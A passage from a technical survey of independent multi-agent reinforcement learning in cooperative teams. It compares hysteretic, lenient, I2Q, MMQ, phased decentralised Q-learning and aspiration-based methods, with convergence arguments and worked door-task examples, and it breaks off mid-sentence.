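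The induction fails when results are random because it requires that the observer's entries never fall. An unlucky result lowers the observer's entry while the agent keeps its old estimate, so the two sides of the identity are no longer equal. The agents' values converge to what the team would earn if it could choose the random outcomes as well as its actions. Wei and Luke note that Lauer and Riedmiller left the random case as an open question.

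### Letting some bad news in

Hysteretic learning keeps the preference for good results but does not ignore bad ones. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat use two step sizes, α for increases and a smaller β for decreases. With δ = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), the agent sets

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βδ if δ < 0.

Setting β = α gives plain Q-learning, and β = 0 gives an optimistic learner that moves its estimate part of the way toward each better result.

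The effect is easy to calculate when the teammate's policy is fixed. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, its estimate x settles, on average, where the average increase αq(1 − x) equals the average decrease β(1 − q)x. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the values used in their matrix games, this gives x = 10q/(1 + 9q). The table compares the three kinds of learner when the teammate chooses uniformly at random. It includes the door task with the extra action C, which works like B.

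| Game | Action | Plain Q-learning | Optimistic update | Hysteretic learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door task | A | 0.45 | 1 | 0.89 |
| | B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Door task with C | A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.81 |
| | B or C | 0.40 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3×3 game | 1 | −5.33 | 8 | 4.67 |
| | 2 or 3 | −4 | 0 | −0.57 |

In the 3×3 game, hysteretic learning corrects the error of plain Q-learning. Action 1 is the better choice whenever the teammate plays it with probability above about 0.13, compared with 0.375 under plain Q-learning. In the door task, the agents make the same choice under both methods. The formula for x increases with q, so the action with the higher success rate always gets the higher estimate, and the agents still give up A when C is available.

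They also stay at B,B once they are there. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the estimated value of B settles at 0.93 and that of A at 0.32. For A to overtake B, it would need more than twenty successes almost in a row, each with a 4.5 per cent chance. So no one can prove that hysteretic learners with these settings reach the optimum quickly, or that they reach it from every start if chance fluctuations are averaged out.

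Hysteretic learners nonetheless did well in experiments. In the 2007 trials on the climbing game, they found the best joint action 99.5 per cent of the time, against 12.1 per cent for plain Q-learners. In a pursuit task on a 10 × 10 grid, where two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey, they did as well as a central learner that chose for both predators. Each predator stored 48,510 values, a fifth of the central learner's 242,550. The 2012 survey tested noisy versions of the climbing game with the same average rewards. In the partly random version, the joint action b,b gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. In the fully random version, every joint action has two equally likely rewards. The table gives the share of 500 trials that ended at the best joint action.

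| Learner | No randomness | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Distributed Q-learning favors b because it ranks actions by their highest reward, and an occasional 14 is higher than a reliable 11. Recursive FMQ, which applies only to one-state games, gives an action a score between its average and its best reward. The more often the best reward recurs, the closer the score is to it. In the door task, an action with success rate q scores (1 − q)q + q × 1 = 2q − q². This score also increases with q, so recursive FMQ too ranks A and B in the same order as plain Q-learning does against a fixed teammate.

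### Leniency that fades with use

Lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually become averaging learners. In Wei and Luke's algorithm, LMRL2, each state-action pair has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent with each use. An agent always averages in a result at least as good as its current estimate. It averages in a worse one only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where θ is a constant set by the designer. With θ = 1, it accepts 2 per cent of worse results at first, 22 per cent after 500 uses of the pair and 95 per cent after 1,000.

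Temperatures also pass backwards from state to state. When an action leads to a state with a high average temperature, a tenth of that average is mixed into the action's own temperature. Agents visit early states far more often than late ones, so without this step they would stop being lenient in early states before later rewards had propagated back. Temperature also controls exploration, so the agent chooses almost at random when temperatures are high and always takes its highest-valued action once a state's average temperature drops below 2.

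Accepting a share κ of bad results has the same average effect as hysteretic learning with β = κα, so lenient learners rank the actions of the door task in the same order as the others do. With C available and θ = 1, exploration ends after about 640 uses of each action. By then κ is about 0.39, the estimate for A is near 0.52, and the estimates for B and C are near 0.63, so the team is more likely to settle on B or C than on A. Once the leniency is gone, the learners use plain Q-learning, and the poor equilibria that are stable under it become stable again.

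Wei and Luke compared LMRL2 with six other methods on twelve games, tuning each method separately for each game. LMRL2 was in the top group more often than any other method. Distributed Q-learning ranked first on the ordinary climbing and penalty games and last on both games with random state changes. LMRL2's best θ was 10,000,000 for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 for the partly random version and 10 for the fully random one. To choose θ well, the designer has to know in advance how much of the variation comes from chance, which an independent learner cannot observe.

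Neither softened method has a proof for stochastic teams. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat support hysteretic learning with experiments, and Wei and Luke do the same for LMRL2. Jiang and Lu write in *I2Q* (2022) that neither hysteretic nor lenient learning guarantees convergence.

### The 2004 method with lists

Lauer and Riedmiller returned to the random case with a different method in *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). Each agent keeps its values in a list instead of a table with one entry per action. Each position in the list stands for a joint action, and the method assumes that all the agents independently select the same position. According to the survey by Matignon and colleagues, the agents never observe joint actions, and the method has been proved to converge.

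In the door task, suppose agent 1's list reads A, A, B, B and agent 2's reads A, B, A, B. When both agents select position 1 they play A,A, and at position 4 they play B,B. Each agent averages the rewards it gets at each position, and the four averages approach 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.6. Neither agent knows what the other did at position 1, but both know that it gives the highest average reward. Each average now comes from one fixed joint action, so it no longer mixes low rewards caused by bad luck with those caused by a teammate's mismatched action.

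Each agent again has to store as many values as there are joint actions. Matignon and colleagues judge the approach impractical in games with many states, even with a version that shortens the lists. The shared position is also a strong assumption, comparable to a common random seed. If a result with these requirements counts, the 2004 result predates both claims of priority described in the first section, but its agents don't have the small tables that make independent learning attractive.

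### I2Q and the value of a next state

Distributed Q-learning suits small tables. I2Q learns the same values in a way that works with neural networks and with a replay buffer, a store of past steps that an agent keeps learning from even after its teammates have changed their policies.

Jiang and Lu start from what they call ideal transition probabilities. For each of its own actions, agent i supposes that the teammates respond with the combination π*₋ᵢ(s, aᵢ) that has the highest joint Q-value:

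Pᵢ*(s′ | s, aᵢ) = P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π*₋ᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

These probabilities do not move while the teammates learn. In the door task they are 0.9 for a success after A and 0.6 after B. If an agent runs Q-learning on them, its values satisfy

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ Pᵢ*(s′ | s, aᵢ) [R(s, s′) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)].

The maximum of the joint Q-value over the teammates' actions satisfies the same equation. The equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two sets of values leaves them at most γ times as far apart as before. So each agent's optimistic values equal this maximum, and if the team has a single optimal joint policy, each agent's best action is its own part of that policy.

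Nothing in this argument excludes randomness. Determinism comes in when the agent has to find the ideal probabilities without seeing what the teammates do. I2Q does this with a value for pairs of states, the long-run reward of moving from s to s′ and then continuing as well as possible:

Qˢˢ(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γ max Qˢˢ(s′, s″),

where s″ ranges over the states that can follow s′. No action appears in this equation. The teammates' policies affect how often a move from s to s′ occurs but not what it is worth, so an agent can learn these values from old experience. All agents learn the same ones, because they all see the same states.

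In a deterministic team, Qˢˢ(s, s′) equals the joint Q-value of any joint action that leads from s to s′. Agent i can therefore pick the next state with the highest Qˢˢ among those that have followed its action aᵢ in s. This is the state the team would reach if the other agents chose their best responses to aᵢ. Q-learning on these next states converges to the optimal policies.

In the door task without chance, suppose A,A leads to a wide-open door worth 0.9 and B,B to a half-open one worth 0.6. Action A has led to both the wide-open door and the shut one, so its ideal next state is the wide-open door. B's is the half-open door. The agent therefore values A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, as it did with distributed Q-learning.

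When several joint policies are optimal, Jiang and Lu add a small random reward to every pair of current and next states, the same for all agents. Each addition is at most (1 − γ)η, so the discounted total cannot exceed η, and the agents lose at most η by following the altered rewards. This usually breaks ties, but it fails when the tied joint actions lead to the same next state. For example, if A,A and B,B open the same door to the same width, they receive the same addition, so the tie remains and the agents still mismatch half the time. Distributed Q-learning handles this case by storing a policy.

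### How far off I2Q is when the world is random

Under random state changes, the next state with the highest Qˢˢ is the best one that luck can produce. In the original door task that is the open door for both A and B, so both get the value 1. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error, the largest difference between I2Q's values and the true values under the ideal probabilities, by

(Δr / (1 − γ)) × max [(1 − p) / (1 − γp)].

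Here Δr is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, p is the chance that the chosen next state follows when the teammates play their best combination, and the maximum runs over states and actions. If p is always 1, the error is zero. As p falls towards 0, the bound becomes uninformative because it approaches Δr/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible values.

For B in the door task, p is 0.6 and Δr is 1. With γ = 0, the bound is 0.4, which equals the true error of 1 − 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 8.7, while values span at most 10. The true values of A and B are only 0.3 apart, so the agent could be sure of the right choice only if the error were below 0.15.

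Jiang and Lu expect the practical algorithm to do better than the bound. It trains a network to predict the ideal next state, rewarding a high Qˢˢ and penalising distance from next states in the buffer. The penalty pulls the prediction towards frequent outcomes and away from rare lucky ones. When λ, the weight on a high Qˢˢ, was 0, the agents got stuck at a poor solution. When it was 10, the network predicted impossible states. A weight of 0.5 worked well in most of their settings.

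One test of I2Q under randomness had three agents move along a line, by at most 0.1 per step. They earned most when all of them stood at the centre, and a wide ring further out gave smaller rewards. I2Q always escaped this ring when random shifts of up to 0.02 or 0.03 disturbed each move. With shifts of up to 0.04 or 0.05 it sometimes failed, but it still did much better than plain independent learners. On the 3×3 game with penalties of −12, I2Q found the best outcome, while plain Q-learners settled on the inferior one. On random games with several stages, more exploration made I2Q learn faster but made plain Q-learners worse.

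### MMQ and ranges of next states

I2Q has to learn the extra function Qˢˢ and a prediction of one best next state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both with MaxMax Q-learning, or MMQ. For each state and own action, two networks learn the lower and upper limits of the next states that may follow. The agent draws M states from this range and uses the best of them:

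Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max [R(s, s′ₘ) + γ max Qᵢ(s′ₘ, b)],

where the outer maximum runs over the M samples. The name comes from the two maxima, one over next states and one over the agent's own next actions.

The derivation again assumes a deterministic environment. If the range contains the state the best teammates would lead to, a maximum over the whole range gives the right value. If the range contains only reachable states, a maximum over a sample can be too low but never too high. Zhu and colleagues prove that MMQ can reach the optimal joint policy if agents know the next-state and value functions perfectly. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the learned range contains the ideal next state, and rely on experiments to show that it usually does.

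A range can also contain states that no joint action produces. Suppose an action moves an object to −1 or +1, depending on the teammate, and position 0 has the highest value. The range from −1 to +1 includes 0, so the agent values its action for a result the team can never reach. Zhu and colleagues expect the ranges to narrow around the ideal state as the agents improve and their recent experience outnumbers the early exploration. This assumes that the agents already favour the right state when the narrowing begins.

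Randomness makes MMQ fail in the same way as distributed Q-learning. In the original door task, the open door lies within the ranges for both A and B, so both actions get the value 1. To tell them apart, a method has to compare their expected values, averaging over the randomness while the teammates' actions stay fixed.

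## Holding policies fixed in phases, proved to reach an equilibrium

Arslan and Yüksel's decentralised Q-learning (preprint 2015, published 2017) makes that comparison possible because its agents change their policies only at agreed times. Between those times, in an exploration phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed and only learns values. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning provably works, and at the end of the phase the agent can move to a best reply.

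### One exploration phase

Each agent has a basic policy that assigns one action to each state. At each step of a phase, the agent follows this policy with probability 1 − ρ and takes a uniformly random action with probability ρ, the experimentation rate. It updates its individual Q-values as usual, with step sizes that reset at the start of each phase. Because the environment is fixed during a phase, these estimates approach the value of each action given the teammates' current behavior.

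When the phase ends, the agent lists every policy that, in each state, chooses an action whose estimate is within a tolerance δ of the highest. If its basic policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent keeps it with probability λ, which Arslan and Yüksel call inertia, and otherwise picks a policy from the list at random. The agent may then reset its estimates, and all agents begin the next phase at the same time.

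The tolerance handles ties. The estimates of two equally good actions are almost never exactly equal, so an agent without a tolerance could abandon a best reply because of noise.

### Two agents who swap for ever

Suppose that in the door task agent 1 starts with A, agent 2 starts with B, and ρ = 0.1. Agent 1's partner mostly plays B, so agent 1 learns that A is worth 0.045 and B 0.57, as a plain Q-learner would at B,B. Agent 2's partner plays A on 95 per cent of attempts, so agent 2 learns that A is worth 0.855 and B 0.03. Both agents have correctly learned their best replies. Without inertia, both switch, and the team moves from A,B to B,A. One phase later they switch back for the same reason, and they continue swapping for ever. The door opens only when one of them happens to experiment.

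Inertia breaks the cycle because it sometimes lets only one agent switch. With λ = 0.5, both switch with probability 0.25, both stay with probability 0.25, and exactly one switches with probability 0.5. In the last case the agents match, and neither has a reason to switch. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten phases is about 0.1 per cent.

From A,B, the team reaches A,A if only agent 2 switches and B,B if only agent 1 does. With equal inertia, the two outcomes are equally likely. If agent 1 has inertia 0.9 and agent 2 has 0.1, the team settles on agent 1's starting action 90 per cent of the time, whether that action is A or B. The success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 do not affect the result.

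The agents could also avoid the cycle by taking turns, but they would have to agree on an order beforehand. An agent can use inertia without any such agreement and without knowing that it has teammates.

### Weakly acyclic games

The theorem covers weakly acyclic games, which include teams and some games where agents have different rewards. A strict best-reply path is a sequence of deterministic joint policies in which exactly one agent changes its policy at each step, always to a best reply that raises its own value from at least one state. A game is weakly acyclic if at least one such path leads from every deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium, even if other paths cycle.

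Every stochastic team is weakly acyclic. If a joint policy is not an equilibrium, some agent has a strict best reply. That reply is optimal from every state, so when the agent adopts it, the team's value rises from at least one state and falls from none. Each such step therefore increases the sum of the values over all states, so a path of these steps can never return to an earlier joint policy. A finite team has finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium, where no agent has a strict best reply.

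In matching pennies, by contrast, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. One player always wants to change, so the game has no equilibrium without randomness and is not weakly acyclic. Arslan and Yüksel give a second algorithm, in which each agent spends a phase comparing its basic policy with one randomly chosen alternative. It works in an even larger class of games, but the extension doesn't help teams.

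In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled dynamics, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, are guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in every game, even when there is only one equilibrium. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they found that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play can still reach an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, wherever one exists. The first result matters less in a team, because an agent that knows its own reward also knows everyone else's.

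### The convergence theorem and its proof

Arslan and Yüksel assume that some sequence of joint actions can take the process from any state to any other, and they require the tolerance and the experimentation rate to be positive but small. For any ε the designer chooses, if all phases are longer than some finite length, the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every phase from some point on. If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the agents settle permanently at one equilibrium with probability 1.

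The proof compares the learners with an idealised process in which every agent knows its best replies exactly and applies the same inertia. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between the values of two actions in the same state, over all agents and all deterministic policies the teammates might follow. In the door task with γ = 0, the two actions differ in value by 0.9 against a partner who plays A and by 0.6 against one who plays B, so g = 0.6.

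A phase is good if, by its end, every agent's estimates are less than half of min(δ, g − δ) from the true values against the teammates' basic policies. After a good phase, the estimates of an agent's best actions are less than δ apart, so these actions all pass the agent's test. Any other action has a true value at least g lower, so its estimate is more than δ below theirs and it fails. The agent's list is then exactly its set of best replies. In the door task with δ = 0.3, a phase is good if all estimates are less than 0.15 from the true values.

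Two kinds of error can spoil a phase. The first comes from the teammates' random actions, which shift the values the agent is learning. Arslan and Yüksel show that this shift goes to zero as the experimentation rate ρ does. In the door task the shift is at most 0.45ρ, so a phase can succeed with any ρ below 1/3. In the climbing game ρ must be below about 0.08, because above that rate plain Q-learners prefer c to b against a partner who favours b.

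The second error is sampling noise, which longer phases reduce. The agents have only finitely many basic policies, so one phase length can work for all of them. It must also work for any starting estimates. If two learners start from different estimates but see the same experience, their estimates get steadily closer. Arslan and Yüksel use this to show that one phase length is enough for all starting estimates in a bounded set.

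If the team is at an equilibrium, a good phase leaves it there with certainty, since every agent finds its own policy on its list. If the team is elsewhere, let L be the number of steps that suffice to reach an equilibrium along a strict best-reply path from any joint policy. Over L good phases, the team follows such a path with at least some fixed probability p, because at each step the right agent may switch while inertia holds the others still. Suppose that the chance of a bad phase among any L in a row is at most q. The probability x of being at an equilibrium then satisfies

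x after L more phases ≥ (1 − q) [x + p(1 − x)].

This raises x towards (1 − q)p / (q + (1 − q)p). In the door task L = 1, and p = 0.5 when λ = 0.5. If one phase in a hundred is bad, the formula gives 98 per cent. For the strongest version of the theorem, Arslan and Yüksel lengthen the phases fast enough that the probabilities of a bad phase have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many phases are then bad, and after the last of them the team reaches an equilibrium and stays there.

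The theorem guarantees that long enough phases exist but doesn't give their length. Arslan and Yüksel simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a noisy record of whether both players cooperated last time. This game is weakly acyclic but not a team game. The agents were at an equilibrium 26 per cent of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93 per cent with 100 steps, and 99 per cent with 1,000 steps.

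### A team at B,B stays there

When both agents play B and ρ = 0.1, each agent finds only B on its list, so it keeps B. The inertia λ has no effect, because an agent uses it only when its current policy has failed the test.

An agent would leave B,B only if a phase gave it a badly misleading estimate of A. In 1,000 attempts, it tries A about 50 times and succeeds about twice. With a tolerance of 0.3 and an estimate for B near 0.57, it would drop B only if A had succeeded in about 44 of those 50 tries. Longer phases make such a result even rarer, so the long phases required by the proof also make the team more likely to stay at B,B. A later method escapes B,B by having agents deliberately try other policies.

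The starting policies and the coin tosses therefore determine which joint policy the team ends up with. The table covers the case where the agents pick their first actions at random, λ = 0.5 and every phase is good.

| Game | Chance of ending at the optimum | Reward there | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door task | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Door task with C | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3×3 game | 1/3 | 8 | 0 |
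| Climbing game | 1/3 | 11 | 7 |

This still improves on plain Q-learners that explore uniformly throughout training, which never reach the optimum in the last three games. In the climbing game, agents that start at c,c now always reach b,b, whereas plain learners with a 10 per cent exploration rate stop one step before it.

### How long the phases have to be

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, worked out phase lengths that are sufficient for the same algorithm, with a constant step size inside each phase. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a phase needs about

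(1/μ) × [1 / ((1 − γ)⁵e²) + τ / (1 − γ)]

steps. Here μ is the long-run frequency of the state and action that an agent tries least often, τ is roughly the time the process takes to forget where it started, and e is the accuracy the estimates need. Since e is at most g/16, close values are expensive to tell apart. If B,B opened the door with probability 0.01 instead of 0.6, g would fall to 0.01 and the first term in the brackets would be 3,600 times as large.

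The numbers of agents, actions and states affect the bound mainly through μ and τ. Some state may be reachable only if all N agents choose particular actions for H consecutive steps, and agents whose basic policies avoid it reach it only by experimenting at the same time. With A actions per agent, Gao and colleagues therefore bound 1/μ by a quantity proportional to (A/ρ)^(NH+1). With A = 2, ρ = 0.1 and H = 1, one more agent multiplies this quantity by 20. Their bound on τ also grows by a factor of 20, so the term with τ becomes 400 times as large. The permitted ρ shrinks as agents join, which increases these bounds further. Independent learners avoid storing a value for every joint action, but in the worst case their learning time still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

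The number of phases can also be large. Each step of a best-reply path in the proof requires one agent to pick one particular policy while the others keep theirs. An agent with S states and A actions has A^S policies to choose from, so with two agents, ten states, two actions and λ = 0.5, the lower bound on the chance of a given step is about 1 in 4,000.

These are worst cases, and the bounds are loose even in small ones. For the door task, written as a game with one state, the bound for agents who know their best replies exactly asks for 36 phases to reach an equilibrium with probability 0.99. The true number, starting from a mismatch, is 7. (The version in which the agents walk back to the start falls outside the theorem, since the agents are at the start on every second step and Gao and colleagues exclude processes with such a fixed rhythm.)

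They also tested the algorithm on a team of two agents that steer one object across a grid, one vertically and the other horizontally. Both agents lose 1 per step until the object arrives. Using longer phases and more of them raised the probability of reaching an equilibrium.

### Phases without a common clock

A common clock is a strong requirement for agents that may not know about each other. In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) let each agent choose its own phase lengths, as long as all of them lie between T and RT steps for some shared T and R. The lower limit gives each agent time to learn, and the upper limit bounds how many times its teammates can change policy during one of its phases.

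A teammate may now switch policies in the middle of an agent's phase, so part of the agent's data reflects the teammate's old policy. Step sizes that decrease as 1/n, which the original algorithm allows, handle this badly because they give every experience in the phase equal weight. Suppose an agent has tried an action 200 times when its teammate switches. After 50 more tries, the old experience still makes up 80 per cent of the estimate. With a constant step size of 0.08, its weight would be 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. With 1/n step sizes, reaching that level would take about 12,700 tries after the switch.

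With constant step sizes, the estimates never settle. For example, at B,B with ρ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.08, an agent's estimate of B keeps fluctuating around 0.57 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The theorem is therefore weaker than the strongest one for synchronised phases. For any ε, if the step sizes are small enough and T is long enough for those step sizes and for R, then at every sufficiently late time the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε, though it may never settle permanently.

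In their proof, Yongacoglu and colleagues group the moments when agents may switch policies into busy intervals. These are separated by quiet stretches of at least T/N steps, long enough for the effect of outdated experience on the estimates to fade. Each agent has at most R + 1 chances to switch during a busy interval, so there is a fixed minimum probability that only the right agent switches and inertia keeps the others on their current policies.

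Whether an agent switches depends on its data, so the fact that nobody has switched is evidence about the data, and the usual convergence theorem does not allow for that. The proof therefore follows the estimates the agents would have had if all basic policies had stayed fixed from a given moment. These match the real estimates until an agent switches.

In simulations, two agents played a two-state game in which they did best by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. Each agent drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. The share of the 500 runs at an equilibrium rose from 26 per cent at the start to 62 per cent after 10,000 steps and 98 per cent after 40,000.

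### Learning in turns

In multi-agent alternate Q-learning, or MA2QL (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), one agent at a time runs Q-learning while the others keep their policies fixed, and the agents take turns in rounds. Two agents never change policies at the same time, so the method needs no inertia, but the agents must agree on a schedule of turns.

Convergence follows from the same argument that shows teams are weakly acyclic. The learning agent faces a fixed environment, and a better policy for it is better for the whole team, so the joint policy never gets worse. When no agent can improve it alone, the team is at an equilibrium. Su and colleagues prove that value estimates within a fixed error are enough, provided that each agent has a single best action in every state and the error is too small to hide it. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, their bound gives 73 sweeps through an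 agent's table for an error of 0.1. Where actions tie, they suggest adding a small random amount to the rewards.

They state that the equilibrium need not be optimal. In the door task, a team that starts at A,B ends at B,B if agent 1 learns first and at A,A if agent 2 does. A team that starts at B,B stays there whichever agent learns first.

Su and colleagues' experiments included a random game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each. MA2QL came close to the optimum in fewer than 100 learning steps, while plain independent learners took about 2,000 and ended lower. MA2QL also did better than a version that calculated each agent's values exactly from the known probabilities. They suggest that the randomness of sampling and exploration led to a better equilibrium, which is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents reach.

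Jiang and colleagues also ran MA2QL with neural networks on simulated robots and on battles in the video game StarCraft, where it matched or beat plain independent learners. The proof does not cover these versions, because the agents learn partly from old experience. The researchers point out that following the theory strictly would mean collecting fresh data in every turn, which is very inefficient.

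### Policy gradients in potential games

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions in small steps that raise its expected reward. The corresponding convergence theorems cover Markov potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy alone. Teams are a special case, with the shared value as that function. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents using a rescaled gradient converge to an equilibrium if their steps are small enough. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) shows that agents using the ordinary gradient, computed exactly, need on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a joint policy where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient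 for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduce this to the order of 1/ε for the rescaled gradient, under mild assumptions and with exact policy values.

These guarantees also promise only an equilibrium, which may not be the optimal joint policy. If both agents in the door task start by playing A with probability 0.3, each finds that A opens the door 27 per cent of the time and B 42 per cent. Both shift towards B, which makes A even less attractive, and the team ends up at B,B.

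## Judging each phase against the best past result, proved to reach the optimum

A team at B,B in the door task stays there because each agent looks only for a better reply to its partner's current policy. But if the agents have ever played A,A for a whole phase, each has earned more than B,B can give and could remember that. *Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Stochastic Control and Coordination Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019; journal version 2022) builds an algorithm on this kind of memory. The algorithm keeps the exploration phases of Arslan and Yüksel but changes what an agent does when a phase ends.

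### Scores, levels and two rates of random search

During a phase, an agent follows its basic policy, experiments at rate ρ and learns individual Q-values as before. At the end, it scores the phase by adding up, over all states, the learned value of the action its basic policy picks. Its level is its best score from the last W phases minus a small tolerance d. The agent is satisfied if its score reaches the level and dissatisfied otherwise.

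A satisfied agent has a small probability σ of drawing a new basic policy uniformly at random from all its policies, and a dissatisfied agent has a much larger probability ω of doing so. Otherwise, the agent moves to a best reply with inertia, although the designer may choose any other rule for dissatisfied agents.

In the door task with a single state, γ = 0, ρ = 0.05 and d = 0.075, an agent's score is about 0.88 at A,A, 0.59 at B,B and 0.02 at a mismatch. If the agents played A,A in one of the last W phases, the level is about 0.80. At B,B both agents score below that, and with ω = 1 both draw a new action at random, so each phase they have a one in four chance of reaching A,A until they do.

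Game theorists had already used levels of this kind, under the name aspiration learning, in games with a single state, where an agent can compare rewards directly. When the state changes, a low reward may come from a bad state, or from a good policy that gives up reward now to reach a better state later. The agent therefore has to compare values learned over a whole phase, and those values are noisy.

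### Why the optimum gives every agent its best score

Each agent sees only its own scores, so the method works only if the same joint policies give every agent its best score. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that this is true in a team.

Let V*(s) be the highest value any joint policy can achieve from state s. At an optimal joint policy, agent i's value for its action in s is V*(s), so its score is the sum of V*(s) over all states. At any other joint policy, agent i's value for its action in s is what the team would earn if agent i took that action now and then played a best reply to its teammates. The team could achieve this value, so it can't exceed V*(s).

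It remains to show that if the joint policy is not optimal, the value of agent i's action is strictly below V*(s) in some state s. Suppose instead that it equals V*(s) in every state. Then agent i's policy is a best reply, so its values are the values the team earns. The team earns V*(s) from every state, so the joint policy is optimal, which is a contradiction. Every joint policy that is not optimal therefore gives every agent a strictly lower score than an optimal one does.

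The argument and the theorems also cover common-interest games, where the agents' rewards may differ but all agents strictly prefer the same joint policies. Few other classes of games have allowed such results. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) reports that, before recent methods that let agents exchange one-bit signals, researchers had studied how to reach the best equilibrium in special classes of stochastic games, such as common-interest and no-conflict games.

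### Why the memory is finite

An agent that never forgot its best score would eventually set itself a standard it could rarely meet. Suppose each phase gives an agent in the door task 100 tries of A. At A,A it succeeds on about 88 of them, but roughly once in 4,000 phases it succeeds on 98 or more. If it never forgot that phase, its level would stay at 0.905 or higher, and an ordinary phase at A,A would reach that level only about one time in five. The agents would keep abandoning the optimum. With a window, the lucky score drops out after W phases.

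But a window can also drop the optimum's score. With W = 10 and ω = 1, once the agents leave A,A, each phase of their search has a 0.75 probability of missing it, so about 6 per cent of searches last longer than the window. The best score still in memory may then be the one for B,B. If so, both agents are satisfied the next time they reach B,B, and they leave only by experimenting, which they do at the small rate σ. With σ = 0.001, about 1,000 phases pass before one of them tries A, and the search that follows is equally likely to end at A,A or B,B. If satisfied agents never experimented, the team could stay at B,B permanently. A window of 50 phases makes losing the optimum's score very unlikely, since fewer than one search in a million lasts that long.

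### The Markov chain argument

The proof starts with an idealised team in which every agent knows whether the current joint policy is optimal. Each agent draws its next policy at random with probability σᵢ if the joint policy is optimal and ωᵢ if it isn't. The next joint policy depends only on the current one, so the sequence of joint policies is a Markov chain.

Let S be the sum of the σᵢ, and let P be the product over all agents of ωᵢ divided by the number of policies agent i has. From an optimal joint policy, the team stays put if no agent draws at random, which has probability at least 1 − S. From any other joint policy, the team jumps to a given optimal one with probability at least P, because every agent may happen to draw its own part of it. If m is the long-run share of phases that the team spends at an optimum, then

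m ≥ m(1 − S) + (1 − m)P,

and rearranging gives

m ≥ 1 − S / (S + P).

The share therefore tends to 1 as the satisfied rates go to zero while the dissatisfied rates stay fixed. In the door task with σ = 0.001 and ω = 1, S is 0.002 and P is 0.25, so the team spends at least 99.2 per cent of its phases at A,A. The true figure for the idealised team is 99.6 per cent. The bound is lower because it counts every random draw as a departure, even though half of the draws leave the agent's action unchanged.

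Real agents don't know whether they are at an optimum, but they act exactly like the idealised team in any phase where three conditions hold:

- every agent's Q-values are accurate enough to identify its best replies;
- every score in every agent's window is close to its true value;
- the team has played an optimal joint policy recently enough for all agents to remember it.

Under these conditions, an agent is satisfied if and only if the joint policy is optimal. Arslan and Yüksel showed that Q-learning becomes accurate while everyone's policy is fixed, so long phases make the first two conditions likely. The random draws make the third likely too. Whatever has happened before, every joint policy has at least a fixed positive probability φ of being chosen for the next phase, so the chance of missing the optimum for W phases in a row is at most (1 − φ)ᵂ. The designer can make this as small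 as they like by choosing a long enough window.

The last step is to show that occasional failures of these conditions don't add up. Any two current joint policies each give a probability to every possible next joint policy, and the smaller of the two probabilities can be summed over all next policies. Dobrushin's coefficient, c, is the smallest such sum over all pairs of current policies. If c is positive, each phase shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions to at most 1 − c of its former size, so the effects of the starting point and of past errors fade. With n joint policies and transition probabilities that are off by at most τ, the total error levels off at no more than 2nτ/c. In the door task above, c is about 0.25 and n is 4, so holding the error to 0.025 requires every transition probability to be right to within about 0.0008.

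### What the theorems promise

Theorem 1 makes the same assumptions as the equilibrium theorem of Arslan and Yüksel, with an additional upper limit on the new tolerance d. The constants come in a fixed order:

1. Choose any ε > 0 and any dissatisfied rates ωᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. There is then a limit such that the satisfied rates σᵢ may take any positive values below it.
3. For these rates there is a minimum window length, and each agent may choose its own window above it.
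4. For these windows there is a minimum phase length.

If every phase is at least that long, then

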